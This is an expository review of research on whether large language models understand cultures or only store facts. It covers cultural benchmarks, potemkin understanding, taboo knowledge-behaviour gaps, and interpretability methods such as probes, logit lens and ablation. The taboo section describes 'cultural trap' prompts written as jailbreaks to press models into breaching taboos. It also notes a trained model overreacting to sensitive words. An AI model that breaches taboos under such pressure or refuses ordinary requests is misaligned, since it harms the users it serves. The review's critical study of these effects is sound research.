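# Cultural Knowledge and Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models: What Internal Representations Can Show

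## The difference between knowing cultural facts and understanding a culture

Large language models learn to predict how a piece of writing continues by training on vast collections of text. From this text they also learn a lot about how people live in different countries, such as what they eat, how they greet one another, and what they consider rude. Researchers have written many tests of this knowledge, and since 2025 several groups have also looked for it inside open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. These groups want to find out whether a model that correctly answers questions about a culture has learned how cultures differ or has only stored separate facts.

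In Indonesia, people generally don't open a gift as soon as they receive it, and a model may well give that answer when asked. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) turns this custom into a scene in which a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host what to do with it. One would expect a person who understood the custom to do more than state it. They would notice that this party differs from one where hosts open presents right away, even if nobody named the country. They would expect the same restraint at a wedding, or when the conversation switched to Indonesian, and would have some idea of the custom's purpose, perhaps to spare the guest embarrassment. They would put aside a gift they received in Jakarta and doubt a guidebook that claimed Indonesians open presents immediately.

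### What researchers mean by "cultural understanding"

From here on, cultural knowledge means the ability to produce or recognise correct statements about a culture, such as statements about a common dish or a gift-giving custom. Cultural understanding means holding the differences between cultures in a form that applies to new cases, guides behaviour and can be used to judge new claims. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and many anthropologists regard culture as something people do rather than something they hold in their heads. These working definitions don't settle either dispute.

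Published papers often use "cultural understanding" to mean something closer to a test score. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly, as grasping culturally specific concepts, spotting stereotypes and applying cultural knowledge in context, but its main measure is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Some of those questions are demanding, because the set goes beyond plain facts to cover the meaning behind a practice, misleading claims, and problems that require several pieces of cultural information at once. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) draws conclusions about "cultural understanding" partly from questions such as which side of a car the driver sits on in China, which a model could answer well by memorising a table of traffic rules.

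Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, split cultural understanding into knowledge specific to one culture and the ability to capture how values differ between cultures, and they use separate question sets for facts and values. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, argue that a competent model must also apply its knowledge flexibly to a particular user's situation. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "cultural reasoning" only for choosing and justifying interpretations or actions that depend on a culture's norms, and distinguishes it from cultural facts. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, add that a system should be able to respond differently to different cultures and recognise when doing so is inappropriate. For example,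 some people want software to understand their regional dialect but not to answer in it.

Researchers can test all of this from the outside by reading a model's answers, but Arif and colleagues point out that the answers don't show why a model failed. When a model gives the host bad advice, it may lack the fact about Indonesia, or it may have the fact but something else in the prompt may have overridden it. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's computation to tell them apart.

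### What happens inside a model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Gift" is probably a single token, while an unusual place name may take three or four. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, which are processing steps that share a general design but have different learned numbers. The three models that Arif and colleagues examined have 32, 48 and 64 layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state.

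A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives but adds to it. Yamamoto and colleagues write the step as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and $f$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part that works on each token separately. The running sum that these additions build up is the residual stream. In the birthday scene, attention is what allows the word "Indonesia", early in the prompt, to affect the hidden state at the last token. From the last token's final hidden state the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Arif and colleagues therefore read the residual stream at the token where the answer starts.

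A neuron is a single number within one of these parts. The MLP in each layer has thousands of neurons, and each one helps determine how strongly one fixed list of numbers enters the sum $f$. Setting a neuron to zero removes its list from the sum. Yamamoto and colleagues also count numbers inside the attention part as neurons.

### Four tests for understanding

The expectations about the birthday party can be turned into four tests of a model: separation, generality, use and checking. These are this reference's own working criteria, and the field has no agreed standard. Someone with a stricter definition of understanding could reasonably ask for more.

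A model passes the separation test if its internal states differ by culture beyond what the names and language in the prompt explain. Changing even one word of a prompt changes the hidden states, so a difference between an "Indonesia" prompt and a "Canada" prompt may reflect only the two words. Suppose researchers write many party scenes without naming the country and train a simple classifier to tell from the hidden states where each scene takes place. The model passes if this classifier clearly beats one that uses only the text, for example by counting telltale words such as "rupiah".

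To be general, the same internal difference must appear across wordings, tasks, topics and languages, and must link facts with norms and values. The internal difference between Indonesia and the United States in the birthday scene should also appear when a colleague brings a souvenir, when the prompt is in Indonesian, and when the model writes advice in its own words instead of picking an option. A model fails if the difference appears for the textbook sentence about opening gifts but disappears when a story describes a host putting a parcel on a side table without stating the custom. The link to values is harder to test with this custom because the Indonesian gift record has no value labels. Arif and colleagues gave each norm up to three, from a list based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. For example, a record about avoiding direct criticism in Thailand is labelled "interpersonal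 conformity".

A model's hidden states can contain information that does not affect what the model writes, so researchers have to test separately whether the model uses it. They change the internal state and check whether the model's behaviour changes to fit the culture. For example, if they shift the state away from Indonesia and towards a country where people open presents at once, the model's advice should change from setting the gift aside to opening it, while its answers to arithmetic questions stay the same. If the advice does not change, the model was probably not using that part of the state. If the output turns to gibberish, the researchers have damaged the model and learned little about culture.

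Checking means using what the model holds about a culture to accept true claims in the prompt and reject false ones. Each of Arif and colleagues' records includes a true norm and its contradiction, which could be used to test this. If the prompt places the party in Indonesia and says that people there open gifts immediately, a model that passes still advises the host to wait. If the prompt gives the true custom, the model follows it. A model fails if it follows both statements or ignores both. A model can pass the test for use and still fail this one. In that case, researchers can change its advice by altering its internal state, and so can anyone who types a false custom into the prompt.

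### The question sets and the survey

Most studies of how models represent culture internally rely on a few existing question sets, and a good score means different things on different sets.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee et al., 2024) collects everyday facts about 16 countries and regions in 13 languages, using 500 question templates on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. A typical question is what preschool children usually eat as a snack. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other countries, so a model has to tell cultures apart, not just rule out nonsensical options.

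*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve a seat (a packet of tissues). For each question, at least four of five annotators from that place agreed on the answer. The easy version offers four options. In the hard version, the model judges each option true or false and scores only if it gets all four right, which random guessing achieves 6.25% of the time. Chiu and colleagues got 40.4% on the easy version, against 25% by chance, without using the questions. They picked whichever option a text-comparison program rated most similar to the country's name. Part of a good multiple-choice score may therefore come from word association rather than knowledge of cultural facts, let alone understanding of a culture.

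Rao and colleagues built NormAd, a dataset of 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Each story leaves out the country and ends by asking whether someone behaved acceptably, with yes, no or neutral as the possible answers. In one story, a dinner guest clears his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer for Egypt is no, because leaving a little food there signals abundance. Alongside the story, the model receives the country, the country with a general value, or the exact rule. Comparing its answers across these conditions shows how much context it needs to answer correctly.

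NormAd takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an educational website that Australian organisations launched to inform the Australian public about other cultures. Arif and colleagues drew on the same site, as did *CultureForest* (2026), a set of 5,378 scenarios about applying norms. A language model wrote the scenarios in all three sets. Agreement between results on these sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simplification in the Atlas would carry over into each of them. Human checks only partly address this problem. The crowd workers who validated a sample of NormAd came from the United States, Mexico and India, and they checked whether the stories matched the Atlas, not whether the Atlas matches life in the 75 countries covered.

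The World Values Survey (WVS), by contrast, records what people say about their own beliefs. Its joint data with the European Values Study for 2017 to 2022 cover more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, according to the latter's notice of *new dataset versions*. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such answers to place countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Inglehart's values* lists the questions behind it, which concern the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and a preference for obedience and religious faith over independence and determination. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains it as the degree to which people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. Researchers can compare distances between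 countries in the survey with distances between a model's hidden states for the same countries. They can also have a model predict survey answers, as in the WorldValuesBench question set. Yamamoto and colleagues score each prediction by how close it is to the country's most common answer.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Studies typically reduce thousands of respondents to one answer per country. Nearly all studies of culture inside models use the country as their unit, a practice carried over from earlier work on outputs. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 papers, found that 37 used geographical region as a proxy for culture and 35 used language. In a separate sample of 57 papers, Zhou and colleagues found that 36% relied on nationality and 28% acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group. Countries are a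 practical choice because their names fit into a prompt, and surveys and reference works are already sorted by country.

How much an experiment misses by using country to stand for culture depends on its purpose. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lies within countries. They suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, in *On “Nationology”*, defend the nation as a unit. They argue that culture belongs to groups by definition, and that averaging over many people removes individual noise and reveals a nation's central tendencies. Both can be right, since national averages may differ reliably and still be poor predictors of any one person's values. But an experiment that varies only the country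 can detect only what a model represents about national tendencies, and culture includes a good deal more than those.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 question sets and criticised several for hiding ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within countries, and one for overlooking people who live abroad. One set puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. BLEnD does better because it has separate entries for West Java and Indonesia, and for North and South Korea. Even so, Myung and colleagues report that the most popular answer to a question received an average of only 3.16 votes from five annotators. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agree least when they judge scenarios from their own country, possibly because familiarity brings exceptions to mind.

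This matters most when checking claims about the gift custom. Indonesia has hundreds of ethnic groups and several large religions, so Arif and colleagues treat the norms in their records as preferences that vary between individuals. It is false that Indonesians as a rule open presents immediately, but a user who says her own family in Bandung does so may well be right, and a model would be wrong to correct her.

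## Models that state a custom correctly and then fail to apply it

A guest who can explain that Indonesians usually put wrapped presents aside will probably follow the custom at a party in Jakarta. Language models often state a rule correctly and then break it in the next task, so a correct statement of a custom is weaker evidence that a model will follow it than that a person will.

### Why exams work for people

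An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. A student who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

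Mancoridis and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Take all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku, and call this set $\mathcal{X}$. An interpretation is a function $f$ that labels each string in $\mathcal{X}$ valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People hold only some of the conceivable interpretations, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of those. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

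$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly has understood the concept. This holds only for interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. A model with an interpretation that no person would hold can answer the whole keystone correctly and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the facades of the Potemkin villages, and they call each case that such a model gets wrong a potemkin.

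The argument applies to rules, not isolated facts. Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is not a concept in this sense, because nothing else follows from it. The Indonesian gift custom is closer to a concept, because it determines what to do on many occasions.

To measure how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to classify examples of each concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones. For the concepts a model defines correctly, the potemkin rate is the share of these later questions it gets wrong. Guessing would get half the classification questions right, so they double the share for that task to make a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing.

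The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Their potemkin rate was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The classifying rate is twice the error rate, so the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

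That last step suggests that models can be inconsistent in how they interpret a concept, which is worse than a consistent misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and asked them in a separate query which it was. The models' disagreement with themselves averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance. In an automated version, models that had correctly answered a question about a concept wrote new questions about it, answered them and graded the answers. This gave a potemkin rate of at least 0.62, again with 1 as chance. The models that disagreed with themselves most may not have a single interpretation $f$, because their verdict on a string depends on how someone asks for it.

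Mancoridis and colleagues offer weak support for their claim that people who understood a concept would not make these errors, because they give examples of errors, not human scores on the same tasks. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably miss it in a Reddit post, which is the kind of text the psychology questions used. The measured rates may therefore exaggerate how far models differ from people. Mancoridis and colleagues are still right that nobody can assume a short exam rules out a model's mistakes, because nobody knows in advance which mistakes it can make. When they lengthened the exam by also requiring correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, its score on ten further questions rose only modestly.

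### Taboos that models recognise and then breach

In China, a green hat is a bad present for a man because it implies that his partner has been unfaithful. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories and tested 12 model configurations in English, Chinese and Spanish. For each taboo, they used both a direct question, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, and a "cultural trap", a request that does not mention the taboo, such as one for help picking out a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend.

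The models breached the taboo in 63% to 92% of the traps, depending on the model and the language. For two models, He and colleagues sorted the taboos by whether the model recognised them in direct questions and respected them in traps. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised and respected 27% of the taboos, recognised but breached 68%, and failed to recognise about 5%. Across all three languages, the two models recognised but breached 49% to 76% of the taboos.

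Both halves of this result are weaker than they appear. GPT-4o-mini answered only 76% of the direct English questions correctly, yet it is counted as recognising 95% of the taboos. Each taboo has three or four direct questions on average, so a taboo probably counts as recognised when the model gets some of them right. If one correct answer out of three is enough, a model that guesses with a 50% chance of being right on each question would be counted as recognising seven taboos in eight.

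GPT-4o wrote the traps under instructions to produce "jailbreaks" that press a model to ignore the taboo, and reviewers had instructions to delete any trap that failed to draw a violation. This selection partly explains the high breach rates. The grading also counts a response as a breach if it avoids the offensive content but does not point out the problem. One sample prompt asks for a short story in which two characters smoke together in a busy Spanish café. A model that writes the story may have knowledge of the smoking ban but leave it out because the request doesn't call for it.

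A training experiment by He and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They trained Qwen3-8B on 3,114 examples, mostly answers from the World Values Survey. Only 658 were traps, each paired with an example answer that refused, gave the reason and suggested an alternative. In English, the share of taboos that the model recognised and breached fell from 63% to 22%, while its accuracy on direct questions rose only from 76% to 78%. If missing facts had caused most of the breaches, accuracy should have risen more as breaches fell. But the training could have taught the model to bring relevant customs to mind, or merely to refuse requests that look like traps. When He and colleagues trained it on traps alone, direct accuracy dropped to 69%. They attributed the drop to the model overreacting to sensitive words, which fits the second explanation.

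### Giving the model a hint

If a model has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it, a reminder should help. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* with SAGE, a set of 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish about 210 concepts. One is the Chinese *yuan*, which has no true Spanish counterpart and is misrepresented by the obvious translation, *destino*. The questions place a concept in a scene, such as a film discussion or a wedding, without naming the concept. Seven models answered with no help, with a one-sentence definition, and with a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ.

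| Model (Chinese questions) | No help | Definition | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the cultural knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it. The results in the right-hand column can't support this, because the explanation contains much of what the question asks for. GPT-4o's jump from 0.41 to 0.85 after a one-sentence definition is more interesting, since a definition leaves a good deal for the model to fill in. But the definition still supplies some of the content as well as identifying the concept. A cleaner test would give the model only the concept's name. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this. It compares prompts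 with and without explicit cultural context and reports gaps of more than 10% in most of the models it covers.

Some of the low scores may have little to do with culture. About a fifth of the SAGE questions are true or false, so guessing on those alone would earn around 10%. The weakest model scored 4% in Chinese and 3% in Spanish, probably because it failed to give a usable answer to many questions. Guo and colleagues mark a missing answer as wrong.

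### How much societies differ, and how they change

Most norms are less striking than the taboos printed in guidebooks, and models are worse at telling societies apart on these ordinary norms, such as whether one may read a newspaper in a particular setting. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 scenarios. The scenarios place 15 behaviours, including talking, flirting and kissing, in 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

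Within a scenario, the spread of the models' 90 estimates was between 43% and 49% of the spread of the 90 survey averages. The correlation between estimates and survey averages across societies, which shows whether the models had the right societies at the strict and lenient ends, was only 0.23 to 0.33 when averaged over scenarios. It was much higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people writing about cultural differences mention kissing and flirting more often.

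The main finding, that models make societies look too similar, is partly to be expected, because anyone who knows little about a society should guess close to the average. If estimates correlate with the truth at about 0.25, the guesses with the smallest squared error would spread only about a quarter as widely as the real values. The weak correlations are therefore the more serious problem. They may be partly due to the survey, since its samples are not nationally representative and about 70% of respondents were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, the correlation with the student averages was still only 0.30.

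Eriksson and colleagues also prompted the models in local languages, which removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread for a subset of 16 societies. This suggests that English prompts had left some knowledge unused, though the extra variation matched the surveyed differences better in only two of the four models. No model reproduced the surveyed differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers say they can't tell whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to draw it out.

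When a prompt names no culture but a model responds as if it had named one, that culture is the model's default. With no society named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. When the ratings were compared with the survey instead, the United States ranked anywhere from 4th to 24th closest.

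Models do considerably better on broad values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to predict how people in 40 countries answer ten World Values Survey questions. They plotted the predictions on the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map, where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. On average, the models placed countries 0.15 to 0.24 units from their latest surveyed positions. When the prompt did not name a country, their answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units away.

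The same models were much less reliable when Daryani and colleagues asked about particular years between 1999 and 2023. For the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model's estimates moved between 45% and 68% of the real distance. Most countries in the sample drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right by moving every country that way. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the order of each model's estimated changes between surveys. If the estimates reflected when a country had changed, shuffling should make them match the real changes less closely. Only Gemini passed this check in every version of the analysis.

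Six countries, including Indonesia and Japan, had reversed direction. The four models reproduced these reversals in 4 of 24 cases, counting only sharp turns that covered at least half the real distance. Naming the year of the latest survey hardly changed how close the answers were. Daryani and colleagues caution that the models may still contain the history, even if a simple instruction about dates doesn't retrieve it.

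This pattern also raises doubt about the successes, because a model could get the recent positions right in two ways. It could have memorized them from descriptions of the map of countries, which is well known, or inferred them from everything it has read about family, religion and authority in each country. A model that inferred them might be expected to follow the changes better, but the training text probably contains less about older decades, which could also make the changes harder to follow.

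### Looking at the pattern instead of the answers

Researchers can also measure which countries a model treats as alike, regardless of whether its individual answers are correct. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* does this for eight models, 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion and currency. According to *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, the researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each possible answer. They then compare these probabilities for every pair of countries to map their similarity.

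Effective rank counts the distinct patterns in the map, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. Currencies show many patterns and little agreement, because nearly every country has its own currency. Religion has few patterns, but countries split into blocs around them. Food should have many patterns and a lot of agreement, since neighbouring cuisines share staples and methods but have their own dishes.

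All eight models put food next to currency. The researchers take this to mean that models have learned national dishes as separate labels, without the regional ties between them. This is the closest that evidence from outputs comes to distinguishing knowledge of facts from an understanding of how cultures differ, and it suggests that the models only know the facts. However, there is a simpler explanation. If the question asks for a country's national dish, different names are the correct answers, even for a model that knows every shared ingredient. The human benchmark doesn't settle which explanation is right. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary, and they also put national dishes near the country-specific end with currency.

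The researchers also had six models recommend recipes to a simulated user in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had matched the human pattern well, produced better questions and more fitting recipes than Gemma, which does well on factual tests. This is some evidence that the pattern matters for behaviour, but the difference between the two model families could have many other causes. Volunteers who checked a sample also found the recipes repetitive.

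### What a wrong answer and a right answer leave open

Arif and colleagues point out that a model that tells the host in Jakarta to open the present at once may never have learned the custom, or something else may have overridden it. The override could come from the user's evident wish to see the present or from the habits of the model's default culture. The model may also have learned the custom but failed to retrieve it because nothing in the scene prompted it. These failures need different repairs. More text about Indonesia would help if the model never learned the custom, but would do little otherwise.

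If the model gives the right advice, it may have applied a general understanding of how gift-giving differs between cultures, or it may have matched the scene to a stored sentence about gifts in Indonesia. On a multiple-choice test, it may also have relied on a word association or guessed.

Someone could reply that this only shows the tests are too few. With enough variation, a researcher could work out the cause from behaviour alone, as doctors and teachers do all the time. For the wrong advice, the tests might look like this:

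| Change to the test | If the fact is missing | If the model did not retrieve it | If something overrode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about the custom | Still wrong | Right | Right |
| Ask for relevant customs before the advice | Still wrong | Advice improves | Little change |
| Remove the user's wish to see the present | Still wrong | Little change | Advice improves |

The reply is a good one on the question of missing facts. A model that correctly answers many differently worded questions about a custom, in its own words, almost certainly has the fact. Better versions of the experiments by He and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues could establish this with little effort.

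A failure to retrieve is harder to distinguish from an override, because in both cases the model answers the direct question correctly and gets the scene wrong. The tests that should separate them each change more than one thing. Asking for relevant customs first helps the model retrieve the gift custom, but it also puts the custom in writing just before the advice, which may lead the model to give it more weight relative to the user's wishes. Letting a model reason before it answers has the same two effects. In He and colleagues' English traps, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's breach rate from 76% to 69%, and either effect could explain the drop.

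Answers also vary for reasons unrelated to culture. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, put 206 World Values Survey questions to a range of open models and found that the answers often changed with the style of the prompt or the order and labels of the options. Models' stated values in most cases correlated only weakly, at 0.1 to 0.3, with their ratings of actions expressing those values. Larger models gave steadier answers. A researcher filling in the table above would still need to test many rewordings of the question for each cell to tell a real effect from this noise.

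When a model answers correctly, the best behavioural test of whether it understands the custom is to give it new scenes that no website describes. If it handled hundreds of them, it would be hard to argue that it had only memorised sentences. But researchers rarely know what the training text contained, so they can't be sure how new a scene is. Success also wouldn't show whether the model used one representation of Indonesian gift-giving or separate associations that happened to cover the scenes. To find that out, and to learn whether the custom was present in the hidden states while the model was writing its bad advice, researchers have to measure those states.

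## What probes, ablation, patching and steering can prove

Suppose researchers have saved a model's hidden states from when it told the host in Jakarta to open the present at once. They can read those states with a linear probe, a logit lens or a comparison of distances, none of which affects the model. They can also rerun the scene and change the states by ablation, patching or steering to see whether the advice changes. Only changing the states can test whether the model uses what they contain, but a careless change can make the model behave in ways it otherwise never would.

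### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a label, such as a culture, from hidden states. Researchers run the model on a few hundred prompts, save the hidden state at one layer, and train the probe to predict each prompt's culture. They then score it on prompts it has not seen. In the form that Hewitt and Liang (2019) use in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the probe computes

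$$\hat{y} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $A$ has one row of weights per culture. Each row, together with a constant from $b$, gives its culture a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only $A$ and $b$, never the model. A high score shows that a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state is enough to tell the cultures apart.

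However, the probe itself may have learned the task. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that a probe could do well only by memorising words. On the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. The flexible probe's success is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

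The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the check on a probe's accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the score on a control task reflects the probe alone. The hidden states do carry the identity of each word, which is what a probe needs to memorise random labels.

Control tasks are less useful in studies of culture. A probe can memorise a random label only if the same item appears in both training and testing. If every test prompt is about a new custom, the control score drops to chance, but the probe may still rely on a shortcut that works on new items. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for one such shortcut. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will correct a wrong answer when researchers patch them in. Early states succeed more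 often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes score higher than this control. A study of culture could similarly shuffle country labels among prompts in the same language to test whether the probe detects anything besides the language.

The surface baseline, the score a classifier reaches from the text alone, checks for shortcuts more directly. Another check is to probe a copy of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this with the language model BERT, and a probe could still predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. This is possible because a random network preserves some information about the words in its input.

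### How much of an 80% score is about the model

Take an invented probe for ten cultures and 200 test prompts, 20 per culture, none of which names the country.

| Method | Score | Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 20 |
| Classifier that sees only the text | 60% | 120 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 80% | 160 |

The probe is 70 points above chance, but the text alone accounts for 50 of them. The other 20 points are the evidence that the model has added something to the text. They can also be expressed as a share of the text classifier's errors:

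$$1 - \frac{0.20}{0.40} = 0.5$$

The probe makes half as many errors as the surface baseline. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same formula but divides by the error on a control task instead of the baseline's error.

The two classifiers may succeed on different prompts, so researchers should compare them prompt by prompt. Of the 80 prompts that the text classifier gets wrong, the probe must get at least 40 right, and it could get all 80 right if it fails on 40 that the text classifier gets right. With 200 prompts, a gap of 20 points is too large to be due to chance, but trying 32 layers and reporting the best one on the same prompts would inflate it. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on separate data.

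The 60% depends on how good the text classifier is. One that counts letter sequences may recognise Finnish names by their double vowels, but it cannot tell that the god Perun is Slavic. If a classifier with word vectors reached 70%, the probe's lead would shrink from 20 points to 10. Even the full 20 points could come from a model that has only learned which names go with which culture, which is cultural knowledge but may be just a list of names and their cultures.

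*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) reports a surface baseline of 60% and an average best probe score of 79% for ten mythological traditions.

### The logit lens and comparisons of distance

The logit lens shows which word a model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. Researchers take the hidden state at layer $l$ and apply the model's own final steps to it:

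$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the final rescaling and $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that the lens is possible because the residual stream is additive. In the birthday scene, the lens could show at which layer "open" overtakes "wait" as the next word.

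The final steps fit only the last layer's states, so the lens tends to underestimate what earlier layers contain. Chelombitko and colleagues therefore use it only to compare the order of events. They track only the first token of each name, because many names span several tokens. With one model, the lens showed the word "Here" at every layer because the chat format led the model to start its replies that way. A tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, gives more accurate readings, but it doesn't show that later layers use the information it reads.

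Representational similarity analysis compares whole patterns of distance. Researchers average a model's hidden states for each country, giving a list of numbers $e_i$ for country $i$, and measure how similar each pair of countries is:

$$S(i,j) = \cos(e_i - \mu,\; e_j - \mu)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Hidden states share a large common component that would make every pair look alike, so the researchers subtract $\mu$, the average over all countries. They turn the similarities into distances and correlate them with other distances between the same countries, such as those in the World Values Survey.

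A strong correlation would show that the model places countries with similar values close together. But neighbouring countries also share languages, religions and trade, and texts often mention them together, so the model might have learned any of these. A study of countries therefore needs to test whether values predict the model's similarities better than geography and language alone. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 5,000 nouns and eight models. It found that a model's word choices helped predict similarities between its hidden states for new words, beyond what two older language tools and the average of the other models could predict. A study of countries would also have less data than the number of pairs suggests, because 40 countries make 780 pairs but each country appears in 39 of them.

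### Ablation

Ablation removes part of a model's internal state to see what behaviour the model loses. To remove one direction $v$ of length 1 from a hidden state, researchers subtract the state's projection onto it:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

The product $v^\top h$ measures how far the state extends along $v$, and the subtraction makes it zero. If $v$ separates Indonesia from Canada and the model's advice gets worse after the subtraction, the model probably used $v$.

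Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether BERT uses the information that probes detect. They trained a probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect the property. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, yet removing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing detailed parts of speech, which a probe identified with 90% accuracy, cut BERT's accuracy to 12%. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy was practically unrelated to how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

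The drop to 12% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure removed 585 directions from states with 768 dimensions. Removing 585 random directions cut accuracy to 56%. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random removal reduced accuracy more than targeted removal. They then tried a gentler method, which uses the averages of the states to remove one direction per part of speech. Accuracy fell to 65%, against 94% when they removed the same number of random directions. This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, and anyone who removes a "culture direction" should report the same comparison with random removal.

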